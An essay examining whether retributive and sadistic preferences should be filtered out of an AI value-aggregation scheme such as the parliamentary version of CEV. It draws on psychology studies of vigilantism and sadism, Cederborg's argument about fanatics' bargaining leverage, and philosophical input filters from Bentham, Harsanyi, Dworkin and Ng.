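A person who enjoys hurting others has a good reason to look for guilty targets, because other people may then approve. In 2023, psychologists published three studies of vigilantes, people who punish wrongdoers without the authority to do so.

In the first study, a survey of 590 people, about 29 percent said they had monitored others for wrongdoing and punished it on their own initiative. These vigilantes averaged 2.0 on a five-point sadism scale, compared with 1.6 for people who had never done this and could not imagine doing it. But 2.0 is still well below the midpoint, so the typical vigilante disagreed with most of the sadistic statements. Vigilantes also scored higher on communal narcissism, an inflated belief in one's own kindness and concern for others.

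The third study offers a better way to separate the motives. The psychologists showed 370 Americans a video of a university instructor who moved a class to suit his gym appointment and then insulted a student in a hijab when she objected. Half the participants read that another instructor had made a similar comment and nothing had happened to him. The rest read that he had lost his job, received threats and become clinically depressed. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to post the video on social media.

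On average, people were less willing to post the video after reading how badly the other instructor had suffered. Ruth would be less willing too if she thought the consequences were out of proportion to the insult. Sadism did not predict willingness to post when participants had read about no consequences. When they had read about severe consequences, each extra point on the sadism scale was associated with about 1.4 more points, out of nine, on willingness to post.

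Ruth and Simon would differ in this way if the judge doubled the burglar's sentence, so the result suggests that researchers can detect the two motives in groups by varying the severity of a punishment. It is much less useful for identifying individuals, because sadism and communal narcissism together explained only 7 percent of the differences in willingness to post among participants who had read about severe consequences. The contrast between the two conditions also has borderline statistical significance, and participants only said what they would do.

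### Less interest in justice

Psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of empathy, often accompany sadism. Among 295 students in the second vigilante study, the two correlated at 0.61. If the wish to punish were mainly a wish to hurt people, we might expect people with these traits to punish more than others.

Zhuo Yang and colleagues found the opposite in *Psychopathic traits predict reduced social punishment*. According to Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, they surveyed more than 13,800 adults in China about imaginary cases of unfair behavior. People with more psychopathic traits said they were less likely to punish the wrongdoer, especially if they were only observers. They could recognize unfairness but cared mostly about unfairness to themselves.

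Yang's team then had 93 university students play games for money. Students with more psychopathic traits punished less often and less severely than others when punishing an unfair player cost them money, but just as often and as harshly when it was free. The sample was small and mostly female, and in the larger survey people with these traits were less willing to punish even when it was free. Still, the results are evidence that ordinary punishment does not come mainly from callousness. They also suggest that charging for punishment may discourage some people who care little about justice. A bargain over AI values would lose that deterrent if an AI let people punish without giving anything up.

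### Can pleasure change what people think is deserved?

So far, the evidence suggests that sadists want different things from most people who punish. A filter could still fail if enjoying someone's suffering leads a person to believe it is deserved. Like Peter, he could then sincerely say he wants only justice.

Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *I Like It Because It Hurts You*, found signs of this in how people judge victims. Across several studies with a total of 2,653 participants, including police officers, people who scored higher in everyday sadism were more likely to blame victims. They also felt more pleasure at the victims' suffering and less concern for them, which the researchers think explains the blame. The link remained after controlling for other personality traits, and it appeared in everyday life as well as in responses to written cases.

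High scorers also remembered less information about cases of sexual assault. This could make a sadist's judgment worse even if he tried to be fair, because he would know less about who had done what to whom. In the second vigilante study, students with higher sadism scores rated acts of vigilante justice, such as chasing and assaulting a driver who had sped past children, as more effective and less harmful than other students did. Someone who underestimates a punishment's harm will think a harsher one is proportionate.

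Most of Nielsen and Pfattheicher's evidence is correlational, so it does not establish whether the enjoyment or the blame came first. A man who already blames a victim may find it easier to enjoy her suffering. But if the researchers are right, Nietzsche's suspicion is partly true of some people, because their pleasure in suffering helps produce their belief that it is deserved. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that an ideology can let sadists do what they enjoy while still thinking of themselves as virtuous.

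### What a correlation of 0.25 can tell a filter

The six-country survey allows a rough estimate of how often sadism accompanies the wish for extreme punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a correlation of 0.25 between wanting hell to be created and scores on the ASP-8, a sadism questionnaire. The researchers chose the ASP-8 because it has no questions about whether people deserve to suffer, so someone could not score high just for being a harsh retributivist.

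A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing how sadistic people are doesn't help us predict how much they want hell created, and a correlation of 1 would mean that both scores put everyone in the same order. With 1,084 participants, 0.25 is far too high to be an accident, but differences in sadism account for only about 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the differences in how much people want hell created. If we picked two participants at random, the more sadistic one would want hell more about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two scores were unrelated.

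Suppose we rank 1,000 people on both measures and take the top 100 on each. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 gives approximately these numbers.

| | Top 100 for wanting hell | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Top 100 for sadism** | 20 | 80 |
| **Everyone else** | 80 | 820 |

If the two measures were unrelated, 10 people would be in both groups instead of 20, so the top scorers for sadism are twice as likely as the average person to be among the strongest supporters of hell. But a filter that removed the 100 most sadistic people would leave 80 of the 100 strongest supporters of hell in the bargain. A filter that classified the 100 strongest supporters of hell as sadists would misclassify 80 of them and miss 80 of the 100 most sadistic people.

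The true correlation may be higher than the measured one, because careless answers and imperfect questions can lower the measurement. If it were 0.4, about 27 people would be in both groups, which is still too few for sorting individuals. The measured correlation could also be too high, since people who tend to agree with any statement would seem both more sadistic and more in favor of hell.

Some other statements predicted the wish for hell better than sadism did. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was with the statement that society should always follow the participant's core beliefs or principles, even if other people disagree. Many supporters of hell may therefore be more dogmatic than cruel. In the first vigilante study, favoring retribution even at some risk of punishing the innocent correlated at only 0.14 with sadism, but at 0.44 with political conservatism.

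Even a perfect sadism questionnaire would only classify people, but a filter on motives has to distinguish between wishes, including those of the same person. Suppose a man thinks a burglar deserves five years in prison but asks for eight because he enjoys imagining the burglar there. Excluding the man would discard his view of what the burglar deserves, and accepting his request would add three years for his pleasure. The filter would have to count the five years and ignore the other three, but none of these questionnaires, games or brain scans can measure how much of a request comes from each motive.

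## What happens if retributive desires enter the bargain unfiltered?

No existing test can separate a wish for justice from a taste for cruelty within one request, so a designer might let every preference into the bargain. People who want extreme punishment are a minority, and the people they want to punish would have delegates too. But whether the majority could outvote the minority or bargain it down depends on the rules, and especially on what the parties expect to happen if they don't agree.

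### Voting as if by lottery

PCEV is the version of CEV in which delegates for every person negotiate and vote in a parliament. The idea of the parliament comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who first suggested it in 2006 to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She would imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. In 2016, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on CEV, applied the idea to humanity, with delegates for people instead of theories.

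*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out rules for the original version. Each delegate has one vote. Under majority rule, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. To prevent this, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. They think an option with 10 votes out of 100 has a 10 percent chance of winning, so everyone who dislikes it has a reason to offer its supporters a compromise.

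For example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates think only human welfare matters, and they favor the pie because she would enjoy it most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly object to it, and 60 want to avoid even a chance of pork. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry.

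A real lottery would occasionally pick an option that almost everybody hates, so Newberry and Ord don't hold one. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know that. The designer can stipulate their ignorance because the delegates are imaginary.

Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament resists fanaticism, in which a theory takes over a person's decisions just because the stakes are enormous if it is true. A theory gets no extra delegates for having high stakes, and all delegates have a reason to avoid extreme options. Arbital describes a related benefit for CEV. Vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because a small group that cares strongly about one issue could concentrate its limited influence on that issue.

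### A minority who want everyone else in hell

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) argues that these rules would give enormous leverage to a few people who want others to suffer. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and that the AI should hurt heretics as much as possible. To keep the problem simple, he assumes that every delegate perfectly represents the person they stand for. He also assumes that the parliament votes only once, on which successor AI to build, since separate votes could produce inconsistent choices.

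The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment. They have few votes, but both they and the heretics' delegates believe those votes give it some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates can remove that chance only by offering the fanatics something better, such as the certainty of a lesser punishment. If the worst punishment an AI could devise is bad enough, the heretics' delegates do best by making such a deal, and nearly all the delegates then vote for an outcome in which nearly everyone suffers.

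The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for a million billion years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the AI could otherwise do something far worse.

Cederborg's fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve torment, and they would vote for it even if negotiation were impossible. That is different from making a threat, since someone who makes a threat usually wants something else and would rather not carry it out. A parliament could deal with threats by ignoring them, so that nobody gained by making them. But a rule against bluffing or blackmail would not stop the fanatics, because their delegates represent them as honestly as a vegan's delegate does when she votes to protect animals.

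Unlike Ruth, the fanatics accept no upper limit on punishment, but they too would say they want wrongdoers to get what they deserve. Their leverage doesn't depend on that description. If Simon wanted the same torment for his own pleasure, his delegate could bargain for it just as effectively.

Cederborg also describes two animal rights activists whom nobody could tell apart in a political debate. Todd opposes suffering, while Jeff wants people to be morally pure. When Jeff learns that many people would keep eating meat even if fully informed, he decides that they deserve punishment. PCEV would help a caring minority protect animals, but it would give Jeff much more influence than Todd because other people have more to fear from Jeff's vote.

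Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's criticism in a note added to Arbital in 2023. He describes the delegates as bargaining from a "random-dictator baseline", which means that if they don't agree, someone chosen at random gets his way. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the others have a 99 percent chance of heaven, worth 0.99, and a 1 percent chance of hell, worth −1. The total is −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand every resource the AI controls. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to use such a baseline.

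Newberry and Ord are still right that a group cannot gain delegates by caring more, but its leverage also depends on how much everyone else fears its vote. This matters little for one person's moral uncertainty, because the theories she finds plausible seldom imply that outcomes should be bad by the standards of the others. It matters more in a bargain among eight billion people, some of whom want others to suffer.

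### How much punishment would the heretics accept?

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose the fanatics are a share p of the voters, and one unit of harm is as bad for a heretic as a broken leg. The heretics' utility is 0 in their preferred outcome, −L under the lesser punishment and −M under the worst one. The fanatics value harm by its square root, so quadrupling the harm only doubles its value to them. This makes them willing to give up a small chance of the worst punishment for the certainty of the lesser one, as Cederborg assumes.

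If they make no deal, both sides expect the worst punishment with probability p. The heretics' expected utility is then −pM, so they will accept any L up to pM. The fanatics' expected utility is p√M, so they will accept any L for which √L ≥ p√M, which means L ≥ p²M. Because p is less than 1, p²M is always smaller than pM, so the two sides always have room for a deal.

Suppose one voter in a thousand is a fanatic (p = 0.001) and the worst punishment is a billion times as bad as a broken leg (M = 10^9). Then L ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000. If the two sides used the Nash bargaining solution to choose a point in this range, each heretic would suffer the equivalent of about L = 346,000 broken legs.

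Without a deal, the heretics' preferred outcome would have won by 999 votes to 1, and nobody would have suffered. Their delegates accept these terrible terms to avoid a lottery, even though nobody was going to hold one.

Telling the delegates the truth would remove the fanatics' leverage, but it would also bring back majority rule. Cederborg points out that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. His follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), explains why this is more dangerous with a powerful AI than in ordinary politics. Today, nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of the population without difficulty or risk, and a majority with only a weak desire to persecute them won't risk a civil war to do it. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk. The lottery assumption therefore offers large minorities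 some protection.

Suppose half of the voters agree with Ruth that the burglar deserves five years in prison, and the other half want him to go free. By the same arithmetic, with M at five years and p at 0.5, the two sides would accept anything from 1.25 to 2.5 years. Ruth's side has half of the votes and gets at most half of the sentence it thinks is just, while one fanatic in a thousand can obtain enormous suffering for everybody else. Ruth has little leverage because the worst outcome she would vote for is five years in prison. An unfiltered PCEV therefore gives people less influence over punishment if they want it to be proportionate.

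The fanatics' real share is unknown. If it were 5 percent, which the six-country survey on creating hell does not rule out, and M were still a billion, L would range from 2.5 million to 50 million. But the survey's participants wanted hell for evil people, and few of them can have considered everyone except themselves evil. If a group wants to torment only a small part of humanity, fewer delegates have reason to fear its votes. The other delegates may also care less about protecting the people the group has singled out.

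Many supporters of hell might also change their minds under idealization, which is a serious reason to expect fewer fanatics in the parliament than in a survey. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that some fanatics may keep their values even after idealization. Nobody can test this yet, and with M at a billion, the argument holds if just one voter in a thousand keeps such values.

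### Is there a limit to how bad an outcome can be?

One reader of Cederborg's post objected that real preferences are bounded, so there is a limit to how bad a person can consider any outcome. If the lesser punishment is already close to that limit, the worst punishment cannot be much worse, and the heretics would gain almost nothing from the deal. The reader compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the cost of paying him.

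Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not small enough to raise the puzzle of Pascal's mugging. He agreed that the heretics would refuse a lesser punishment that was almost as bad as the worst, but he thinks a clever AI could always find something far worse. In his example, the heretic can comprehend the lesser punishment, while the worst might be beyond human comprehension. The heretic's idealized delegate would still understand the worst punishment and want to avoid it.

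A low enough limit does make a large difference. If M is capped at 100 and p is still 0.001, L runs from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the most the heretics would accept is a tenth as bad as a broken leg. More generally, they never accept a punishment worse than pM. Cederborg's example with the million billion minds therefore works only if the worst punishment is, in the heretics' own judgment, at least a thousand times worse than the one in the example. Perhaps nobody's preferences distinguish between horrors on that scale. In that case the fanatics would have to settle for something less extreme, and he has not shown that his example would happen.

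But the objection works only if the limit is low, and boundedness alone doesn't guarantee that. A limit of a billion leaves the original range unchanged. A limit of 100 means that a heretic would rather accept a slightly less than 1 percent chance of the worst torment an AI could devise than break a leg for certain. Few people would take that gamble, so a cap this low would be a design choice that overrides what people want.

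Cederborg added that his conclusion doesn't depend on extreme torment. Suppose a man wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra resources or a greater say over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the larger the bonus he can get, so people gain from being hateful even if no one ends up suffering.

### What happens if the talks fail?

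The imaginary lottery is only one possible disagreement point. A designer could give each party a share of the AI's resources instead of a chance to control all of them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar approach to charity in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, in which a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right divides her money among charities in proportion to her confidence in the theories that recommend each one. If one party in a thousand were a fanatic, fanatics would control a thousandth of the AI's resources.

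Giving people who want to punish heretics a share of the resources, instead of a chance to control all of them, helps only if they cannot use their share to hurt anyone else. If harm grows in proportion to the resources behind it, they could use a thousandth of the resources to inflict a thousandth of the worst punishment for certain. For the heretics, this is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of the whole punishment. What matters about any disagreement point is therefore whether it includes punishment, and we can use the Nash bargaining solution to calculate how much difference this makes.

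Suppose, again with invented numbers, that groups A and B have one unit of resources to split, and that A's members think B's members deserve to suffer. The agreement also sets B's punishment, x, anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A's utility is its resources plus 0.2x, and B's is its resources minus 0.5x, so full punishment is worth as much to A as 0.2 units of resources and is as bad for B as losing 0.5 units.

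Suppose first that if the talks fail, B gets half of the full punishment and neither group gets any resources. A's utility would then be 0.1 and B's would be −0.25. Since punishment hurts B more than it benefits A, both groups can do better if A gives it up in exchange for a larger share of the resources. They then have 1 unit to share, compared with a combined −0.15 if the talks fail, so their total gain is 1.15. The product of their gains is largest when each gains 0.575, which gives A 0.675 units and B 0.325.

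If failure means no punishment and no resources, both groups start from 0 and split the resources evenly. A wants the punishment as much as before and again agrees to drop it, but now gets only 0.5. The prospect of punishment if the talks failed had raised A's share by 0.175 units, just as Ann's outside work raised her share of the 100 pounds.

If the weights are swapped, full punishment is worth 0.5 to A and lowers B's utility by only 0.2. If bargaining fails, there is still no punishment and neither group gets any resources. Punishment now adds more to A's utility than it takes from B's, so A trades resources for full punishment. The total utility is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and each group gets 0.65. A keeps 0.15 units of resources and gets 0.5 from the punishment, while B receives 0.85 units and loses 0.2 from being punished.

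| Value of full punishment to A | Cost to B | If the talks fail | Agreed punishment | A's resources | B's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Half punishment, no resources | None | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No punishment, no resources | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No punishment, no resources | Full | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A disagreement point without punishment therefore stops A from gaining an advantage from what would happen to B if the talks failed, but the bargain itself can still include punishment. If A wants to punish B enough to make concessions in return, B may agree to suffer.

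Each group's weight measures how much punishment matters to that group relative to resources, so the weights do not show that A's satisfaction is greater than B's pain. A might value punishment at 0.5 because its members care passionately about justice, or because they are so rich that they have little use for more resources. B might accept because its members are desperately poor.

### Who speaks for the person punished?

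B is a group, so the people who are punished may not be the ones who get the extra resources. Suppose B has 100 members and the whole punishment falls on one of them. If the other 99 don't care about him, B's negotiator can agree to his suffering in exchange for resources that they keep, even if he hasn't consented.

PCEV gives a heretic his own delegate, but that delegate has only one vote among billions. Cederborg describes a version of his thought experiment in which half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to punish the rest. The potential converts accept because this is their only way to be safe. The remaining heretics then lose the allies who might have helped them negotiate a milder outcome.

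Other victims, such as the million billion minds in Cederborg's example, would have no delegate because they do not exist when the parliament votes. Only the heretics might bargain for them, but the heretics' delegates have already accepted the deal because the alternative is worse.

Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that people have no meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts other people's preferences about them, and he proposes a consent rule to give them that influence. He admits his argument would not persuade someone who hates humanity and would welcome the result. He addresses it to ordinary people, each of whom would be only one of billions deciding what the AI wants to do to them.

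A designer could leave the bargain unfiltered but let the wrongdoer negotiate for himself and refuse any agreement that leaves him worse off than he would be if the bargain failed. If B is a single criminal and the weights are swapped, he accepts full punishment and ends up with a utility of 0.65. An even split without punishment would have given him only 0.5, so he gains from A's desire to see him suffer. Ruth would probably not think he got what he deserved, and Kant, who wanted the court to reject the condemned man's offer to undergo medical experiments, would object to the transaction.

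The designer might avoid this by setting the disagreement point at the sentence a court would impose today. The burglar would then face five years if the talks failed, so he could gain from an agreement on four. But the law would have settled what he deserves before the bargaining began. People who think the law is too harsh or too lenient would have good reason to object to that starting point.

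### Punishments that are not for sale

All of these deals assume that people will trade punishment for something else. They may refuse if they regard punishment as a sacred value, one they will not exchange for money or other material benefits. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on compromise over issues they considered sacred. Offering material incentives to compromise increased violent opposition to it.

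If A's members feel this way about justice, offering them extra resources to drop the punishment could make them angrier. The Nash formula can represent the high value they place on punishment, but not a refusal to trade. In the example with the swapped weights, if full punishment were worth 0.8 or more to A, A would give up all its resources for it. But real retributivists might find it outrageous to give criminals anything in exchange for punishing them.

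*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics tend to see compromise as betrayal, and are therefore more likely to oppose moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters less to them. If Cederborg's fanatics refused every compromise, they would vote for the worst punishment. They would lose in PCEV, because the option with the most votes wins, but a real lottery would give them a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. The heretics might also have sacred values, and if most of them refused to vote for torture at any odds, the deal would collapse and nobody would suffer.

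So under PCEV's actual voting rule, the heretics are safer if either side refuses to bargain. But the idealized delegates may be more willing to compromise than the people they represent, since their job is to get the best outcome they think is available. The experiments on material incentives are also less relevant to Cederborg's deal than to the Nash example, because the heretics offer the fanatics a certain punishment in place of an uncertain one, not money. A fanatic could accept this trade without feeling that he had betrayed his principles.

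Parties with sacred values can still reach agreement. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, say that sacred values make political disputes much harder to resolve, but suggest ways to overcome this by reframing what is at stake. Ginges and colleagues found that violent opposition to compromise decreased when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, suggest that a settlement may require concessions that acknowledge the opponent's core concerns.

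An acknowledgment of guilt might be such a concession for someone who wants retribution, since it was part of what satisfied victims in the revenge experiments. An apology from the burglar might persuade Ruth to accept a shorter sentence, and he would give up very little by making one. A heretic, however, doesn't believe he has done anything wrong. The concession most likely to satisfy the fanatics is for him to say that they are right, and he can't sincerely do that without becoming one of them.

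## What do the proposed filters do with retributive desires?

If the fanatics' leverage comes from what they want, a designer can try to exclude some of those desires from the bargain. Philosophers and economists wrote such rules, usually with bigots or sadists in mind, long before anyone thought of applying them to AI. Four people who care about the burglary can serve as test cases for each rule.

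Suppose a burglar has robbed and beaten an old woman named Vera. Simon wants the burglar to suffer because that would please Simon. Ruth wants him to serve the five years she thinks he deserves. Vera wants her savings back, a house she can feel safe in, and punishment for the burglar. Omar has never met the burglar but wants him to leave prison healthy and able to hold a job, for the burglar's own sake.

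### Counting everything

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham defended utilitarianism, the theory that laws and actions should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He refused to disqualify a pleasure because of its source. He called the pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's pain "wretched", but thought it as good as any other pleasure of the same strength until its bad consequences arrive. He also listed the "pains of malevolence", which a person feels when someone he hates does well.

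On this view, everything the four people feel counts. Ruth's satisfaction at the sentence goes into the sum, but her opinion that the burglar deserves it adds nothing. Bentham regarded the pleasure that punishment gives victims and angry onlookers as a benefit, but he thought it could never justify a punishment by itself, because it never equals the offender's pain.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against the charge that it would approve of genocide if the killers wanted it badly enough, replying that no actual Nazis had such intense desires. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that even weak desires can justify the harm if enough people have them. Suppose torturing the burglar reduces his happiness by a million units and raises each spectator's by one. Utilitarianism would then justify the torture if there were a million and one spectators,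 and an AI serving eight billion people could probably find that many.

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, defend a modern relative of Bentham's view that replaces pleasure with well-being, which includes anything a person values. Someone might feel better for knowing that vicious criminals get their just deserts, just as she might enjoy art or fine wine, and Kaplow and Shavell would count this taste for as much as it actually matters to her. But they give retributive justice no weight as a principle, so if nobody cared whether burglars got what they deserved, desert would give the state no reason to punish them.

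Kaplow and Shavell regard retributivists' talk of restoring a moral balance as a metaphor, not an argument. They also note that most retributivists would leave ordinary lies unpunished even though lying is wrong. They argue that insisting on the deserved sentence for murder can lead to more murders if that sentence deters too few people. In some cases, they add, the only people who gain from the system retributivists consider fairer are criminals who never get caught.

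They also argue that any principle of fairness will sometimes make everyone worse off. In a hypothetical town, all residents are equally likely to commit a burglary, suffer one, and pay for the prison. Fines deter burglars as well as prison does and cost less. Every resident expects to do better with fines, even after counting the satisfaction of seeing burglars locked up. A principle of fairness that still required prison would therefore make them all worse off.

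Chang replies that a theory of fairness could make an exception whenever following it would leave everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell answer that such a theory can rank policies in a circle. Suppose regime A gives all criminals what they deserve, B lets a few off too lightly, and C lets many off too lightly. Judged by desert, A ranks above B and B above C. But if everyone is better off in C than in A, and neither regime is better for everyone in the other two comparisons, the theory must also rank C above A. This is a problem for a designer who wants an AI to choose consistently. It matters less to Ruth in practice, since Kaplow and Shavell agree that one serious policy hardly ever leaves everyone better off than another.

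Chang's more damaging criticism concerns the desire to see people get what they deserve. Kaplow and Shavell think that retributive justice lacks a sound rationale, yet they would make a burglar worse off to please people who believe in it. Chang says that this turns the utilitarian into a "political pollster", who acts on views he considers false because they are popular. He also borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a government can make a poor man happier either by giving him some of a rich man's money or by letting him torture the rich man for fun. If each man ends up with the same utility under either policy, someone who looks only at well-being cannot prefer the first.

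*Economics and Equity* (2003) lists another critique of Kaplow and Shavell, Ward Farnsworth's *The Taste for Fairness* (2002). Its title names the most vulnerable part of their theory, the treatment of fairness as a taste. If enough people feel strongly about desert, Kaplow and Shavell may have to recommend the same sentences as a retributivist, but they would do so because people want those sentences, a reason Ruth rejects. Under their theory, two men who commit identical burglaries and deserve the same sentence could receive different ones because television covered only one of the trials and millions of viewers now care how it ends.

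Kaplow and Shavell reply that it is not an analyst's place to decide what other people should value. They add that most of their argument would still hold under a narrower definition of well-being, so it doesn't depend on counting Simon. Shavell had suggested in 1987 that the pleasure of battering someone might not count toward social welfare.

A designer who counts every desire must also put everyone's desires on a common scale, and the choice of scale can let one obsessive person determine what the AI does. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines a proposal to rescale each person's utilities so that they have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread across the options. A man might want one exact fate for his attacker and find everything else equally worthless. If there are N options, his utilities are 1 for his favorite and 0 for the rest, with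 a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1/√N. Dividing by it makes his favorite worth about √N. An ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so after rescaling her best option is only about 3.5 units above her worst. With 10^24 options, for example, the man's favorite is worth 10^12 units to him. Eight billion ordinary people who all consider it the worst possible outcome would together lose less than 3 × 10^10 units, so the total would still favor his option.

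### Leaving out hostility

John Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about adding up utilities, wanted to exclude some preferences from the sum. Chang quotes his list: "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill toward other people, which cannot oblige anyone to help Simon hurt the burglar out of sadism. Simon still belongs to the moral community, but not "with his whole personality". His sadistic desires are excluded, while his wishes about food and housing count like anyone else's.

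Resentment is the difficult item because it has two possible meanings. Listed beside envy, it might mean a grudge against someone for doing well, and Vera would lose nothing if that were excluded. In ordinary usage, though, resentment is anger at a wrong, the feeling from which Mill derived the sense of justice. On that reading, Harsanyi's rule removes both Vera's wish to see her attacker punished and Simon's wish to watch, but it keeps Vera's wishes for her savings and her safety.

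Harsanyi also counts only "true" preferences, those a person would have with full information, careful reasoning and a clear head. This test might exclude what Vera wants in the fury of the first few weeks, but ten years later she could still calmly want the burglar punished.

Ruth may feel no resentment, since the burglar did nothing to her. Harsanyi's theory excludes her desire for a different reason. He adds up only people's "personal preferences" and keeps their moral preferences separate, and her view about what burglars deserve is a moral one. Omar's kindness counted at first, because Harsanyi included concern for others among personal preferences, though he expected people to care less about strangers than about their families. He later accepted the case for excluding altruism too.

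The philosopher Robert Goodin called rules like these "input filters", and his essay *Laundering Preferences* offers a general way to justify them. On its approach, a designer asks why society adds up preferences and refuses to count those that conflict with that reason, so the designer doesn't have to rely on personal distaste. If the reason is equal respect for everyone, Simon's wish is easy to exclude, because he treats the burglar as a source of entertainment. Ruth's is much harder to exclude, because many retributivists think that punishing a man for what he chose to do is a way of respecting him. A designer who excludes her wish on Goodin's grounds first has to reject that view.

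### Leaving out wishes about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider filter. He thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences and exclude all external ones. Chang gives Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may like the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

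Dworkin's reason for excluding external preferences was equality. If they count, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect him. A burglar with a thousand enemies would do worse than an equally guilty burglar with none. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since the enemies get a say about the burglar's life as well as their own. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the enemies' wishes is undercounting, which fails to show them equal respect. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin has to prove.

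Dworkin later offered a better argument. A Nazi wants Jews to have less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they would work against their own theory if they treated the Nazi's view as just another preference to satisfy. The argument would also exclude Ruth's desire, because she thinks a guilty man's suffering can be good, while a utilitarian thinks it is always bad in itself. But Chang points out that the argument excludes far too much, since it would also remove the preferences of people who hold non-utilitarian egalitarian theories.

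Dworkin's rule excludes the desires of Ruth and Omar, who want something for the burglar and nothing for themselves. Vera keeps her claims to her savings and safety but loses her wish for punishment. The rule is also meant to exclude Simon's desire, but it has a gap, because Simon can say that he wants an experience for himself, the thrill of watching, and that the burglar's pain is only what produces it.

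Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, make this point against Chang, who adopts a version of Dworkin's rule. They say he would exclude a sadist who calls his victims inferior but admit one who simply enjoys their suffering. Chang could reply by asking whether Simon would be just as happy if the burglar's pain were convincingly faked. If so, Simon's preference is personal, and an AI could satisfy it without hurting anybody. If he insists on real pain, his preference is about the burglar.

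Kaplow and Shavell raise other objections that are harder to answer. A ban on preferences about other people would seem to cover love for one's children and even the enjoyment of conversation. It would also cover disapproval of wrongdoing, which is useful because people behave better when they expect it. If only some external preferences are excluded, somebody has to choose which. Kaplow and Shavell also point out an odd side effect. An AI that ignored Simon's cruel pleasures might conclude that he was badly off and, if it favored the badly off, give him more resources, which he could spend on cruelty.

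Chang softens Dworkin's rule by letting people's moral views count in decisions about their own lives. Dworkin would also discount a personal preference that depends on an external one, such as an ascetic's choice to consume little so that others can have more. Chang thinks this would give officials a reason to push the ascetic into consuming more, which no liberal should want. Under Chang's version, if Ruth refused to take the burglar as a lodger because she thought he had not yet been punished as he deserved, an AI should respect her choice. It should still ignore her wish for the state to imprison him.

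### Counting only what people feel

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, thinks Dworkin and Harsanyi excluded too much. If a mother grieves for her dead child, her grief is real suffering, and Ng sees no reason to ignore it just because it is about someone else. He would count "minding", where another person's fate changes how happy you are, but not "concerning", where you care about that person beyond any effect on your own happiness.

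He uses a thought experiment to show that the second exists. A devil makes you choose between two buttons. One sends you to a paradise and everyone else to hell. The other sends you to a very slightly worse paradise and everyone else somewhere pleasant. You will forget this world at once, so you can never feel guilty or proud. Most people would press the second button, even though they would be a little happier with the first.

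Ng ignores such concern because including it counts some people's welfare more than once. In one of his examples, option x gives one person a welfare of 2 and another a welfare of 7, while option y gives them 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher for x, by 9 to 8. The second person also cares about the first and adds half of his welfare to her own when she chooses, so her utility is 8 for x and 5 for y. If we add utilities instead of welfare, the total is higher for y, by 11 to 10, because the first person's welfare has been counted one and a half times.

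The same arithmetic applies when the concern is hostile, though Ng does not work this case out. If Ruth subtracts half of the burglar's welfare from her own until he has suffered what he deserves, his welfare counts for only half as much as anyone else's in a sum of utilities. With two people like Ruth it counts for nothing, and with three, making him miserable raises the total.

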